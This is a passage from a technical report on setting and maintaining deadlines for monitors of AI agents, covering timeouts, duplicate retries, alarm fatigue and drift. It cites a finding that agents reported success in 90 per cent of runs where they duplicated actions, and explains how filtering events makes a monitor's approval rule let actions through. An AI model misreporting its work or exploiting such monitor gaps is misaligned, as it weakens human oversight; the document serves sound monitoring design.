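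The overall timeout rate can be low even when one model times out often. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 10 minutes to decide whether a known vulnerability in a software library affected a project that used the library. Nine models each attempted 75 cases three times, and 98.2 per cent of these runs finished in time. But MiniMax-M2.7 ran out of time in 12.0 per cent of its runs (27 runs) and Kimi K2.6 in 3.1 per cent (7 runs). Together they account for 34 of about 36 timeouts, so the other seven models hardly ever reached the limit.

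The two models were also slow for different reasons. The researchers found that Kimi's timeouts came mainly from long analyses of large projects, and MiniMax's mainly from slow responses by the service that ran the model. The benchmark counts both kinds of timeout as failures. MiniMax judged 71.1 per cent of cases correctly, but the figure would have been 83.1 per cent if all its timed-out runs had ended in the right answer. F(d) therefore depends on both the model and the service that runs it.

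*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) uses a number of rounds as the limit. Several language models debate a question, a judging model scores their agreement after each round, and a statistical test determines whether to stop. In simulations, at most 1 per cent of debates reached a cap of eight rounds, about 3 per cent reached a cap of six, and about 8 per cent reached a cap of four. Lowering the cap from eight to six also lost some correct outcomes that would have come later. Debates on hard questions were affected most. Even with eight rounds, 14.2 per cent of the simulated hard debates reached the cap, compared with none of the easy ones.

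Morandi also ran the method with real models, and 99.5 per cent of the debates on multiple-choice questions reached the eight-round cap. The judge's scores were almost the same whether the models had agreed on a right answer or a wrong one, so they gave the test no basis for stopping a debate. These debates used 32 model calls on average, compared with 15 for debates fixed at five rounds, and accuracy was nearly the same. A higher cap would probably have added only more calls. Even when a high share of runs reach a limit, someone therefore has to check what those runs would have done with more time before raising it.

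### Actions done twice

A false alarm does more harm if the agent reacts by repeating an action. When a tool call times out, it may have failed before it did anything, it may still be running, or it may have finished without its result being visible yet. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, point out that an ordinary retry works in the first case and creates a duplicate in the other two. They consider a retry justified when either the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later, or the service guarantees that a repeat will have no further effect. Services usually provide this guarantee through an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with every attempt at an action so that the service carries it out only once.

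Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents duplicate an action, using 25,930 test runs with simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models duplicated it in 0.5 per cent of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, the same check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56 per cent of runs. Overall, agents reported success in 90 per cent of the runs in which they had duplicated something, so a team that relies on the agent's final report will miss most duplicates.

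Waiting longer before the retry helps only if there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in flight. Li's proof compares two cases. In the first, the original request never runs, so the agent has to retry, say within T seconds. In the second, the request runs after a delay longer than T plus the time a result takes to become visible. The agent observes the same things in both cases until it retries, so it also retries in the second and creates a duplicate. In one set of Li's tests, the delay ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 13 per cent of such requests would still be in flight after an hour. When every service accepted idempotency keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent, with no waiting.

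Agents can still misuse a key. Liu and colleagues showed models a valid key together with an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when they labelled the invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they labelled it "Candidate recovery key". Two other models chose correctly every time.

It is safer for ordinary software to attach the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key computed from the agent's identity, the action's type and content, and a time window. The software should store this key and reuse it for retries. If it recomputed the key each time, a retry would get a new key and lose the protection whenever it fell in the next time window or the model had reworded a message.

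Duplicate repairs can change which deadline is best. If a false alarm leads to a second repair that costs as much as five unnecessary pages, a is 5. At a hang rate of 2 per cent, the costs of the three deadlines are then 0.395, 0.249 and 0.310, so the best deadline is 20 minutes instead of 15.

Retries can also cause more timeouts. *The Agent Wall-Clock Budget That Raced Your Tool's Own Timeout* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent allows 8 seconds for a tool that needs 7.8. Because 1.4 seconds pass before the tool starts, the result arrives after 9.2 seconds, and by then the agent has already repeated the call. Each repeated call lengthens the tool's queue, which makes more calls late. *Understanding Real-World Timeout Problems in Cloud Server Systems*, by Dai, He and colleagues, describes a real case from 2015, when Amazon's DynamoDB database service was down for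 five hours after requests to an overloaded server timed out and the machines that had sent them kept retrying.

### Alarms that people stop answering

The formula assumes that somebody acts on every alarm, but engineers who find that most alarms are false may stop doing so. Shi and colleagues cite earlier studies of security analysts who receive so many false alerts from vulnerability scanners that critical vulnerabilities are hard to find among them. In their own test of 75 cases, 22 of which were real vulnerabilities, the widely used OSV-Scanner had a precision of 27.4 per cent and found 77.3 per cent of the real ones, which corresponds to 17 real vulnerabilities among 62 alerts. Flagging all 75 cases would have given a slightly higher precision of 29.3 per cent.

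These alerts are not about deadlines, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how analysts respond at each level of precision. But 27 per cent is close to the 29 per cent that the 15-minute deadline gives, so it matters how many of that deadline's alarms engineers ignore. Suppose an ignored false alarm adds no cost, while an ignored hang continues until someone finds it an hour after the alert. If engineers ignore a share x of the alarms, the cost of the 15-minute deadline rises from 0.199 to 0.199 + 0.401x. The 20-minute deadline has a cost of 0.210 if engineers answer all its alarms, so the 15-minute deadline loses its advantage if they ignore 3 in 100 of its alarms.

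A team choosing a deadline should consider alarm precision as well as cost, because the cost formula doesn't include the attention people spend on false alarms. If two deadlines cost nearly the same, the one with fewer false alarms is the better choice.

### When the deadline is too long

Dai and colleagues collected 156 bugs involving timeouts from the public bug reports of 11 server systems, including the Hadoop data-processing software and the Cassandra database. They sorted them by cause:

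| Cause | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misused timeout value | 65 | A database client waits about 24 days for a failed server |
| Missing timeout | 42 | A program waits forever for a reply over a congested network |
| Bad handling after expiry | 16 | A client retries 45 times before it reports a failure |
| Unnecessary timeout | 7 | Hadoop kills healthy jobs because they are idle for long periods |
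| Clocks out of step | 7 | A clock jumps forward and all connections expire at once |

The counts add up to 137, and the study's percentages (47, 31, 12, 5 and 5) are shares of that total, not of all 156.

The 24-day wait occurred because the default was the largest number of milliseconds the setting could hold. The developers reduced it to 20 minutes, reasoning that the underlying file system needs about 10 minutes to recover from a failure. Each of the 45 retries took 20 seconds, so the user learned of the failure only after 15 minutes. With the new limit of 3 retries, the user learns of it after one minute.

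Other values in the collection were too short. Hadoop's file system allowed one minute for moving blocks of data between machines. When a move took longer, the software kept resending the request, and applications that depended on it kept failing. The developers raised the limit to 20 minutes. Dai and colleagues note that even that limit may not suit every network.

Only 38 of the 65 misused values were the wrong number. In 10 cases, the program ignored a suitable value that someone had configured. In 8, one setting controlled several operations that needed different limits. For example, one limit was too long for reading data and too short for deleting it. A team that has chosen a good deadline should therefore test that it takes effect, for instance by making the agent hang on purpose.

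Many of the bugs were hard to notice because 83 produced no error message and 16 produced a misleading one. Dai and colleagues say that missing timeouts often left no relevant message. The true share of such bugs may be higher than the table shows, because the researchers searched for reports containing the word "timeout", which would miss a hang that nobody traced to its cause.

An unnoticed hang can hold resources that other work needs. In one of the bugs, a database server waited indefinitely for a number that never arrived, and the server became unavailable. The incident-response agent has the same weakness if it handles one incident at a time. With a 30-minute deadline, an alert that opens just after a hang begins could wait almost 30 minutes before anyone looks at it. The cost per minute c should include those delays.

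Retries within a long deadline can hide a failing component. *Fail-Slow Hardware Failure Bug Analysis and Detection for Cloud Systems* (Dong, Hua and colleagues) studied 48 failures caused by hardware that still worked but more slowly than it should, and lists timeout mechanisms among the software parts that such hardware makes vulnerable. Suppose a faulty network card makes the first attempt at each of the agent's three tool calls hang until its 2-minute cap, and every second attempt succeeds. A run that normally takes 4 minutes now takes 10. It still meets a 15-minute deadline, so the monitor reports nothing until the card fails completely. Shortening the deadline to catch this would cause false alarms in other runs. It is better to record the number of retries and raise a separate alert when it increases.

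### Stating the tolerance in units of time

People may find it hard to agree on how many minutes of a hang equal one unnecessary page. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) offers another way to state what a monitor should achieve. A failure detector is a program that watches another computer and, at any moment, either trusts that it is running or suspects that it has crashed. The paper describes a detector's quality with three measures. Detection time runs from a crash until the detector begins to suspect the computer permanently. Mistake recurrence time runs from one false suspicion to the next, and mistake duration is how long the detector takes to correct one.

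All three measures are times, so a user can write them into one requirement without putting a price on anything. The share of time that the detector is right is not enough, because it doesn't show how often the detector makes mistakes. Suppose one detector repeatedly trusts a working computer for 12 seconds and then suspects it for 4, while another trusts it for 3 seconds and then suspects it for 1. Both are right 75 per cent of the time, but the second makes mistakes four times as often, which matters a great deal if each one wakes an engineer.

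At four alerts a week and a hang rate of 2 per cent, the 15-minute deadline in the cost table causes a false alarm about every five weeks, the 20-minute deadline about every six months, and the 30-minute deadline about every two and a half years. A manager may find it easier to choose among these intervals than to estimate a and c.

Chen and colleagues also show how to calculate a detector's settings from such a requirement. In their example, the detector has to detect a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average, and correct its mistakes within a minute on average. The monitored computer sends regular messages called heartbeats. One per cent of them get lost, and the rest take 0.02 seconds on average to arrive. The calculated settings are to send a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and check for each one 20.03 seconds after it was sent. If the computer crashes just after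 sending a heartbeat, the next one is due 9.97 seconds later, and the detector finds it missing 20.03 seconds after that, 30 seconds after the crash.

A single lost heartbeat does not cause a false suspicion, because the computer has sent two newer ones by the time of each check, and any of the three is enough to show that it is running. All three are lost or late in only a few of every million checks, and a month contains about 260,000 checks.

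A common simpler design restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. Its worst-case detection time is the timer's length plus the longest message delay, which can far exceed the average delay. A monitor that restarts its clock at every entry in the agent's log has the same weakness if log entries can arrive late. Chen and colleagues avoid this by fixing the times of the checks in advance. They prove that no other detector with the same heartbeat rate and limit on detection time is right for a larger share of the time.

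These detectors only catch crashes, however. An agent that keeps repeating a failing query, like the one in run C, can still send every heartbeat on time.

### Replies that lower the cost

A deadline can also have two stages, with a warning first and a more disruptive action later. Suppose the monitor posts a message in the team's chat at minute 15 and pages an engineer at minute 20, and a message about a healthy run costs a tenth as much as a page. At a hang rate of 2 per cent, if people recognise half of the hangs from the message, the cost is 0.190 per run, lower than for any of the single deadlines. If nobody reads the messages, the cost is 0.215, higher than for paging at minute 15 or minute 20 without a warning. The two-stage deadline costs less than the single 15-minute deadline only if people catch at least about a third of the hangs at the first stage.

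Showing the agent its remaining time, as suggested in section 6, can also serve as a warning. Mankind Technologies' *Countdown Timer* adds the remaining time to every tool response, so that an agent running short of time can do the most important tasks first, such as paging a human. But if a tool call hangs, the agent doesn't receive the response containing the warning.

With a progress signal, the monitor can wait longer for a run that is making progress. It might allow 15 minutes without progress and 24 minutes in total. The definition of progress has to exclude mere activity, or run C would keep getting more time by repeating its query. A new query result or a ruled-out cause could count if software other than the agent can confirm it. The total limit is necessary because progress doesn't postpone the harm.

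Pausing the clock during idle time, as in section 6, also reduces false alarms, and Docker does this in a time limit for agents. But the pause can mask failures. According to *Setting Limits*, a page on the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect testing software, background processes that run during a wait don't count as working time, so the total working time can be too low. A process that hangs in the background could then go unnoticed throughout the wait.

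The largest savings may come from choosing a reversible reaction, such as pausing the agent instead of killing it halfway through a repair. If this lowers a from 1 to 0.2, the lowest-cost deadline at a hang rate of 0.5 per cent drops from 20 minutes to 15, so hangs are detected earlier, and the total cost falls from 0.060 to 0.047.

Some of the bugs in Dai and colleagues' study involved a disproportionate response to a timeout. In Spark, a data-processing system, one operation that timed out shut down the whole system, although an error message would have been enough. Cassandra retried an update that it was supposed to make at most once. In another case, an overloaded Cassandra server should have dropped a group of expired queries, but it dropped only those it hadn't started and kept working on the rest, which slowed everything down.

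Software can also keep work that arrives late. Morandi's system marks the answer from a capped debate as a best effort instead of counting it as a failure, so the recipient can decide whether to use it. The article on tianpan.co recommends recording a tool result that arrives after the agent has stopped waiting for it, because the tool may have changed something.

Undoing an action doesn't always remove its effects. Li's benchmark counts a duplicate charge even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice. Pausing the incident-response agent doesn't stop a database restart it has already ordered. When a team estimates *a* for a "reversible" reaction, it should include any effects that remain after the reaction is undone.

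## How does a deadline drift, and how can this be noticed?

Drift is a growing mismatch between a deadline and what people chose it to detect. Even a carefully chosen deadline can stop catching the intended failures within a year, without anyone deciding to loosen or tighten it. The agent may become slower or faster, a "step" may change meaning, or a shorter limit elsewhere in the system may start to end runs first. A script may also refit the deadline every month to the agent's current behavior.

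### The agent changes

Some of the best data on changing run times come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of the agent's turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, an increase of about 20 per cent a month.

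If a company with similar usage had set a 25-minute limit in September, the limit would have cut off fewer than one turn in 1,000 at first, but more than that by January. The lost turns would probably have included some of the most ambitious work, which Anthropic associates with the longest turns. The company's usual statistics might not have shown the change, because the median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. A team whose agent handles four alerts a week would see a one-in-1,000 run about once in five years, so it couldn't detect such a change from its own data.

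Anthropic found that the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. It suggests this may be because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space describes a rebound after the release of the model Opus 4.6. A search found no later figure for this percentile, so it is unclear how well a limit from early 2026 would work now.

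The rise from September to January was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone caused it. Anthropic also lists growing trust among experienced users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as likely causes. A team that reviewed its limits only when the model changed could have missed most of the rise.

A supplier can also change how long an agent runs by changing a default setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on three of its plans would run in auto mode from 14 August 2026. Anthropic expects this mode to enable longer autonomous work. Users who had pinned a different default kept it, so two teams in one company could have the same limit and the same model but different run times.

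Agents can become faster too. Anthropic mentions a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as fast. Suppose a healthy run of the incident-response agent takes 10 minutes, 6 of which the model spends producing output. In fast mode, the run takes 6.4 minutes. A 15-minute deadline still works, but a shorter one would now detect hangs sooner without many false alarms.

Sometimes the people around the agent change instead. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. If each engineer has to answer more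 agents, approvals come later and the time from alert to closure grows, even though the agent works as fast as before. Raising d in response would hide a staffing problem.

Changes to the setup can have an equally large effect. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) describes an overnight run in which coding agents built 11 features of an app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. The model worked for only 26 per cent of that time. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features. This is one developer's experience, but it shows how much a run's length can depend on things other than the model.

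### The unit changes

A deadline that counts steps can drift when somebody edits the monitor's input. Under the rule from section 2, Ferrando's monitor allows a remediation only if the approval is at most 6 steps old, and it counts only the events it receives. Ferrando points out that discarding diagnostic events can therefore make an old approval look recent.

Suppose the agent receives an approval, runs two log queries, creates a checkpoint and then asks to remediate. Each successful call takes two steps. To save computing time, somebody later removes log queries from the monitor's input:

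| Event | Step, all events | Step, without log queries |
|---|---|---|
| Approval completed | 0 | 0 |
| Two log queries, attempted and completed | 1 to 4 | not counted |
| Checkpoint attempted | 5 | 1 |
| Checkpoint completed | 6 | 2 |
| Remediation attempted | 7 | 3 |

If the monitor counts every event, the approval is 7 steps old and the monitor blocks the remediation. If it leaves out log queries, the approval is 3 steps old and the monitor allows the remediation. The agent could then run fifty queries over several hours and the approval would still be 3 steps old. The rule still has a 6-step deadline, but the deadline no longer limits how much the agent can investigate between the approval and the remediation.

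Ferrando gives a condition for a safe filter. If τ and τ′ are two traces, obs(τ) is what the monitor receives from τ, and b(τ) is the correct verdict, then

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⟹ b(τ) = b(τ′).

Ferrando proves that a monitor can always give the correct verdict only if any two traces that look the same to it have the same correct verdict. The filter in the example breaks this condition. Once it removes the log queries, a run with two queries looks identical to a run with none, but under the original rule the monitor should block the first and allow the second. No monitor that receives only the filtered traces can get both right.

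Adding events causes the opposite error. If the run had only one log query, the approval would be 5 steps old and the monitor would allow the remediation. If a software update then added a "started" event to every call, each call would take three steps. The query and the checkpoint would take six steps in total, the approval would be 7 steps old at the remediation, and the monitor would block a run that it allowed before the update.

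Ferrando argues for the effect of filtering out diagnostics but didn't measure it. A related experiment measured the effect of losing other events. When the monitor received only events from MCP tools, it missed the approvals, which came from a local tool, and blocked both of the legitimate reports in the test. That mistake is easy to notice because people complain when their work is blocked, whereas a filter that makes approvals look newer causes no complaints.

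The team can avoid the problem by hiding an event's content while still counting it as a step. Ferrando's monitor already treats other tool calls this way, as neutral events that only advance the clock.

A "per session" limit can lose its meaning in a similar way. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide when to act across many sessions. If such an agent starts a new session every 20 minutes, a 30-minute session limit never expires, even when one incident stays open all day. A deadline that starts with the alert avoids this problem.

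### Another limit ends the run first

The number and its unit can both stay the same while a different limit decides when runs end. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AOS-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a stream of tasks on one shared computer. Their software had separate limits on a request to the computer and on the agent's whole working phase:

| Setting | Request limit | Agent limit | Shorter limit |
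|---|---|---|---|
| Stream of 20 tasks | 14,400 s | 43,200 s | request |
| The same stream with more time | 36,000 s | 43,200 s | request |
| One task at a time, in separate runs | 7,200 s | 5,400 s | agent |

In 15 runs on the 20-task streams, the software gave the agent one task at a time. All 15 ended between 14,400 and 14,405 seconds (about 4 hours), well short of the 12-hour agent limit. To get longer runs, the researchers raised the request limit to 10 hours and did not change the agent limit. Someone who had read only the agent limit might have raised it to 24 hours and seen no effect. In the separate runs of single tasks, the agent limit was shorter than the request limit, and the longest runs stopped at exactly 5,400 seconds.

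The researchers also found a limit that was not in any configuration file. They had set no time limit on grading, but in 54 archived runs the grading ended at exactly 10,801 seconds, which revealed a default limit of three hours. Looking for such clusters is a good way to find hidden limits, because tasks that finish on their own rarely take exactly the same time.

These limits stayed fixed during each experiment, so AOS-Bench doesn't show drift as it happens. It does show the situation that a later change could create. The time a run actually gets is

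min(d, L₁, L₂, …),

where the L's are all the other limits that can stop it, and different people may control each of them.

Suppose the incident-response agent has a deadline of 24 minutes and a backup timer that sends the page at minute 20. To save money, the server team then limits every process to 15 minutes. If the timer is part of the agent's process, it also stops at minute 15, so a stuck agent never pages anyone. A separate monitor with its own clock still reports the violation at minute 24, when the engineer has just enough time left. But a monitor that deletes its obligations when a run ends reports nothing, and the falling number of alarms looks like an improvement.

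### The team refits the number

Refitting a deadline to recent runs seems like the natural answer to a changing agent, but it can cause drift itself. Suppose a typical healthy run takes 10 minutes, all delays grow by 8 per cent a month, and a script resets d each month to 1.5 times the typical delay. The latest safe time is 24 minutes, as in section 3:

| Month | Typical delay | Deadline d | Time between d and the latest safe time |
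|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 min | 15.0 min | 9.0 min |
| 3 | 12.6 min | 18.9 min | 5.1 min |
| 6 | 15.9 min | 23.8 min | 0.2 min |
| 7 | 17.1 min | 25.7 min | −1.7 min |
| 12 | 25.2 min | 37.8 min | −13.8 min |

After a year, the deadline d has grown by a factor of 1.08¹², or about 2.5. The share of late runs hasn't changed, because the delays have grown at the same rate. From month 7, a run can meet its deadline and still leave the engineer too little time to save the orders. If the team had kept d at 15 minutes, the typical run would have missed it from month 6, and somebody would have investigated.

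The 8 per cent is invented, but the longest Claude Code turns grew more than twice as fast for about three months. Timeouts that adapt to recent delays in effect run the same script after every call, so they also lengthen as delays slowly get worse.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for a human version of this pattern. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its rocket boosters failed. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights. Because those shuttles had returned safely, engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, and each decision made the next one easier to justify. The refitting script similarly takes last month's behaviour as its standard for this month. However, the people Vaughan described discussed the evidence and persuaded themselves that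 the risk was acceptable, whereas a script can raise a deadline twelve times without any discussion. Her work supports the general worry about moving baselines, but not any particular rate of drift in agents.

Refitting pushes d down instead if the script keeps only the runs that met the old deadline. This can happen by accident when the software stops late runs and saves no record of them, or when somebody deletes them as failures. Say that d starts at the 90th percentile of all healthy runs. The next refit takes the 90th percentile of the runs that remain, which covers 90 per cent of 90 per cent, or 81 per cent, of all healthy runs. After k refits, the deadline covers a share of

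0.9^(k+1).

After six refits, 48 per cent of healthy runs meet the deadline. The rest cause false alarms, although the agent is as fast as it was at the start. Adding a margin at each refit slows the fall and can stop it, but then the margin determines the deadline more than the data do.

The Claude Code figures show how such a selection can get into real data. A turn ends when the user interrupts it, and in a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. A limit fitted to these turn lengths would partly reflect users' patience. The remedy is to keep stopped runs in the data as censored runs and apply the corrections from section 5.

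### Detecting drift

The simplest check is to record how much time is left before the deadline in every run, not only whether the run was late. If an agent with a 15-minute deadline usually finishes with 6 minutes to spare in January and 2 minutes in April, the team can act before the false alarms start. It should also compare the agent's delay with a fixed target and count its alarms, because each kind of drift looks different:

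| Cause of drift | Time left before the deadline | Delay against a fixed target | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent slows down | shrinks | rises | rises |
| The monitor receives fewer events | grows, in steps | unchanged, in minutes | falls |
| A shorter limit ends runs first | never falls below a certain value | piles up at one value | may fall to zero |
| Refitting to all runs of a slowing agent | grows, in minutes | rises | unchanged |
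| Refitting only to runs that met d | shrinks | unchanged | rises |

A team that watched only its alarm rate would miss the refitting in the fourth row, which is the most dangerous case in the table for the company's orders. It would also confuse the first row with the last, because alarms rise and runs have less time to spare in both. Only the comparison with a fixed target shows whether the agent or the deadline has changed.

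Delays vary from run to run, so the team needs a way to distinguish a lasting change from chance. One well-known test is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for quality control. It adds up small excesses over a target until their total is too large to ignore. If the agent's normal average delay is 9 minutes and the team tolerates 1 minute more, then for each week's average x it updates a sum S:

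S ← max(0, S + x − 10)

S starts at zero, and the team investigates when it exceeds 5. In this invented series, that happens in week 7:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay (min) | 8 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

No single week looks alarming, and every weekly average is well below a 15-minute deadline. The sum rises because the average was above 10 minutes for four weeks in a row. A week with an average below 10 minutes would have lowered it.

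A higher alarm level gives fewer false warnings but slower detection, the same tradeoff as with the deadline. The ten recorded delays in section 4 have a standard deviation of about 4.5 minutes, so the weekly average of four alerts has a standard deviation of about 2.3 minutes. If those averages are roughly normally distributed, an alarm level of 5 produces a false warning about every 40 weeks and detects a lasting rise of 2.5 minutes after about 4 weeks. A level of 9 produces a false warning about every four years but takes about 7 weeks to detect the same rise. Drift usually takes months, so the slower test is often good enough.

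CUSUM works here only if the target stays fixed. If the team resets the target and the sum S at every monthly refit, small rises don't add up from month to month, and S may never reach the alarm level. An average also hides changes that affect only the slowest runs, as in the Claude Code data. To detect such changes, a team with thousands of runs a day can apply the same test to the share of runs that take longer than a fixed limit, such as 25 minutes. CUSUM's decades of use in factories don't show how well it works for agents, whose delays can jump by minutes when one tool call hangs.

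Monitoring the alarm rate requires a logic that can count. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking systems, distinguish two requirements that sound alike. "A drift alarm fires within k steps" fits past-time temporal logic, which describes events that have already happened:

G(drift began k steps ago → O≤k alarm)

A limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving window doesn't fit, because each part of such a formula is only true or false and the logic has no way to add up numbers. For a fixed window, it is possible to list the forbidden combinations instead. But a rule that allows at most 3 late responses in the last 100 would, if written out directly, have to exclude 3,921,225 different sets of four. Kekatos and colleagues recommend a first-order temporal logic with aggregation, which can count and sum, or a stream language that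 calculates with numbers as events arrive. In either one, the rule is short:

number of late responses in the last 100 alerts ≤ 3

To measure the false-alarm rate, somebody also has to judge whether each alarm was false. With four alerts a week, a rise in that rate from 1 to 2 per cent means about four false alarms a year instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small team will usually learn more from CUSUM, because it uses the delay of every run, not only the late ones.

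Kekatos and colleagues say that existing tools could raise drift alarms, but they do not claim to have tested this. Of the 121 works they reviewed, five concern runtime monitoring that could be applied to fact-checking software, and all five come from other fields.

### Ceilings, records and reviews

A fixed ceiling is the most direct protection against upward refitting. The script may propose any value, but the team uses

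d = min(fitted value, latest safe time).

In the refitting example, the ceiling would stop d at 24 minutes in month 7. The agent would keep slowing down, so more and more healthy runs would be late, and by month 12 the typical run would take longer than the deadline. The rising number of alarms would alert the engineer to a slowdown that would otherwise go unnoticed, while there is still time to save the orders. Similarly, a floor can stop a deadline from falling as the script discards late runs, although keeping those runs in the data is better.

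The ceiling can also become outdated. The 24-minute ceiling left the engineer 15 minutes for the repair. If engineers have more agents to look after and need 20 minutes, the ceiling falls to 19 minutes. The costs in section 7 can change too. At a hang rate of 0.5 per cent, the cheapest deadline was 20 minutes. If the company grows until each minute of a hang costs four times as much, the cheapest deadline becomes 15 minutes, even though the agent behaves as before.

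For this reason, a team should store each deadline with the reasoning behind it and a date. For the invented agent, the record might read, "24 minutes from alert to accepted page, from 40 − 1 − 15, set on 1 December 2026, review by 1 March." It should also name the model, the tools, the version of the event filter and every other limit that can stop a run. A later reader can then check whether the 15 is still correct, which they couldn't do if the record contained only the 24.

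The team should review the deadline whenever one of the recorded items changes. If the event filter changes, the team can replay stored traces through the old and new filters and compare the verdicts. Ferrando's software can replay recordings without repeating the agent's actions, and he recommends rechecking the condition on filters after every such change. A single difference shows that the rule's meaning has changed, but matching verdicts on old traces don't prove that the new filter is safe.

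When the model or a tool changes, the team can run the agent on a fixed set of practice incidents and compare the delays with earlier ones. As with the simulated incidents in section 4, one run of each isn't enough. Zhu and colleagues ran the agent Kimi-K3 three times on a workload of 30 tasks under identical conditions, and it completed 30, 6 and 30 of them. In the poor run it worked on only one task at a time. A team that got such a run after an update might blame the update, even though the agent's results already varied that much before it.

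Reviews after known changes would still have missed the growth in Claude Code's longest turns, so deadlines also need a review date. That date is also a good time to make the agent hang on purpose, as section 7 suggested, and record when the alarm came and what stopped the run. If the deadline is 24 minutes and the run ends at minute 15, another limit stopped it first. Neither Ferrando nor Zhu and colleagues tested whether such reviews prevent drift. Their work supports the narrower point that a filter or a second limit can change a deadline's effect without changing its value.
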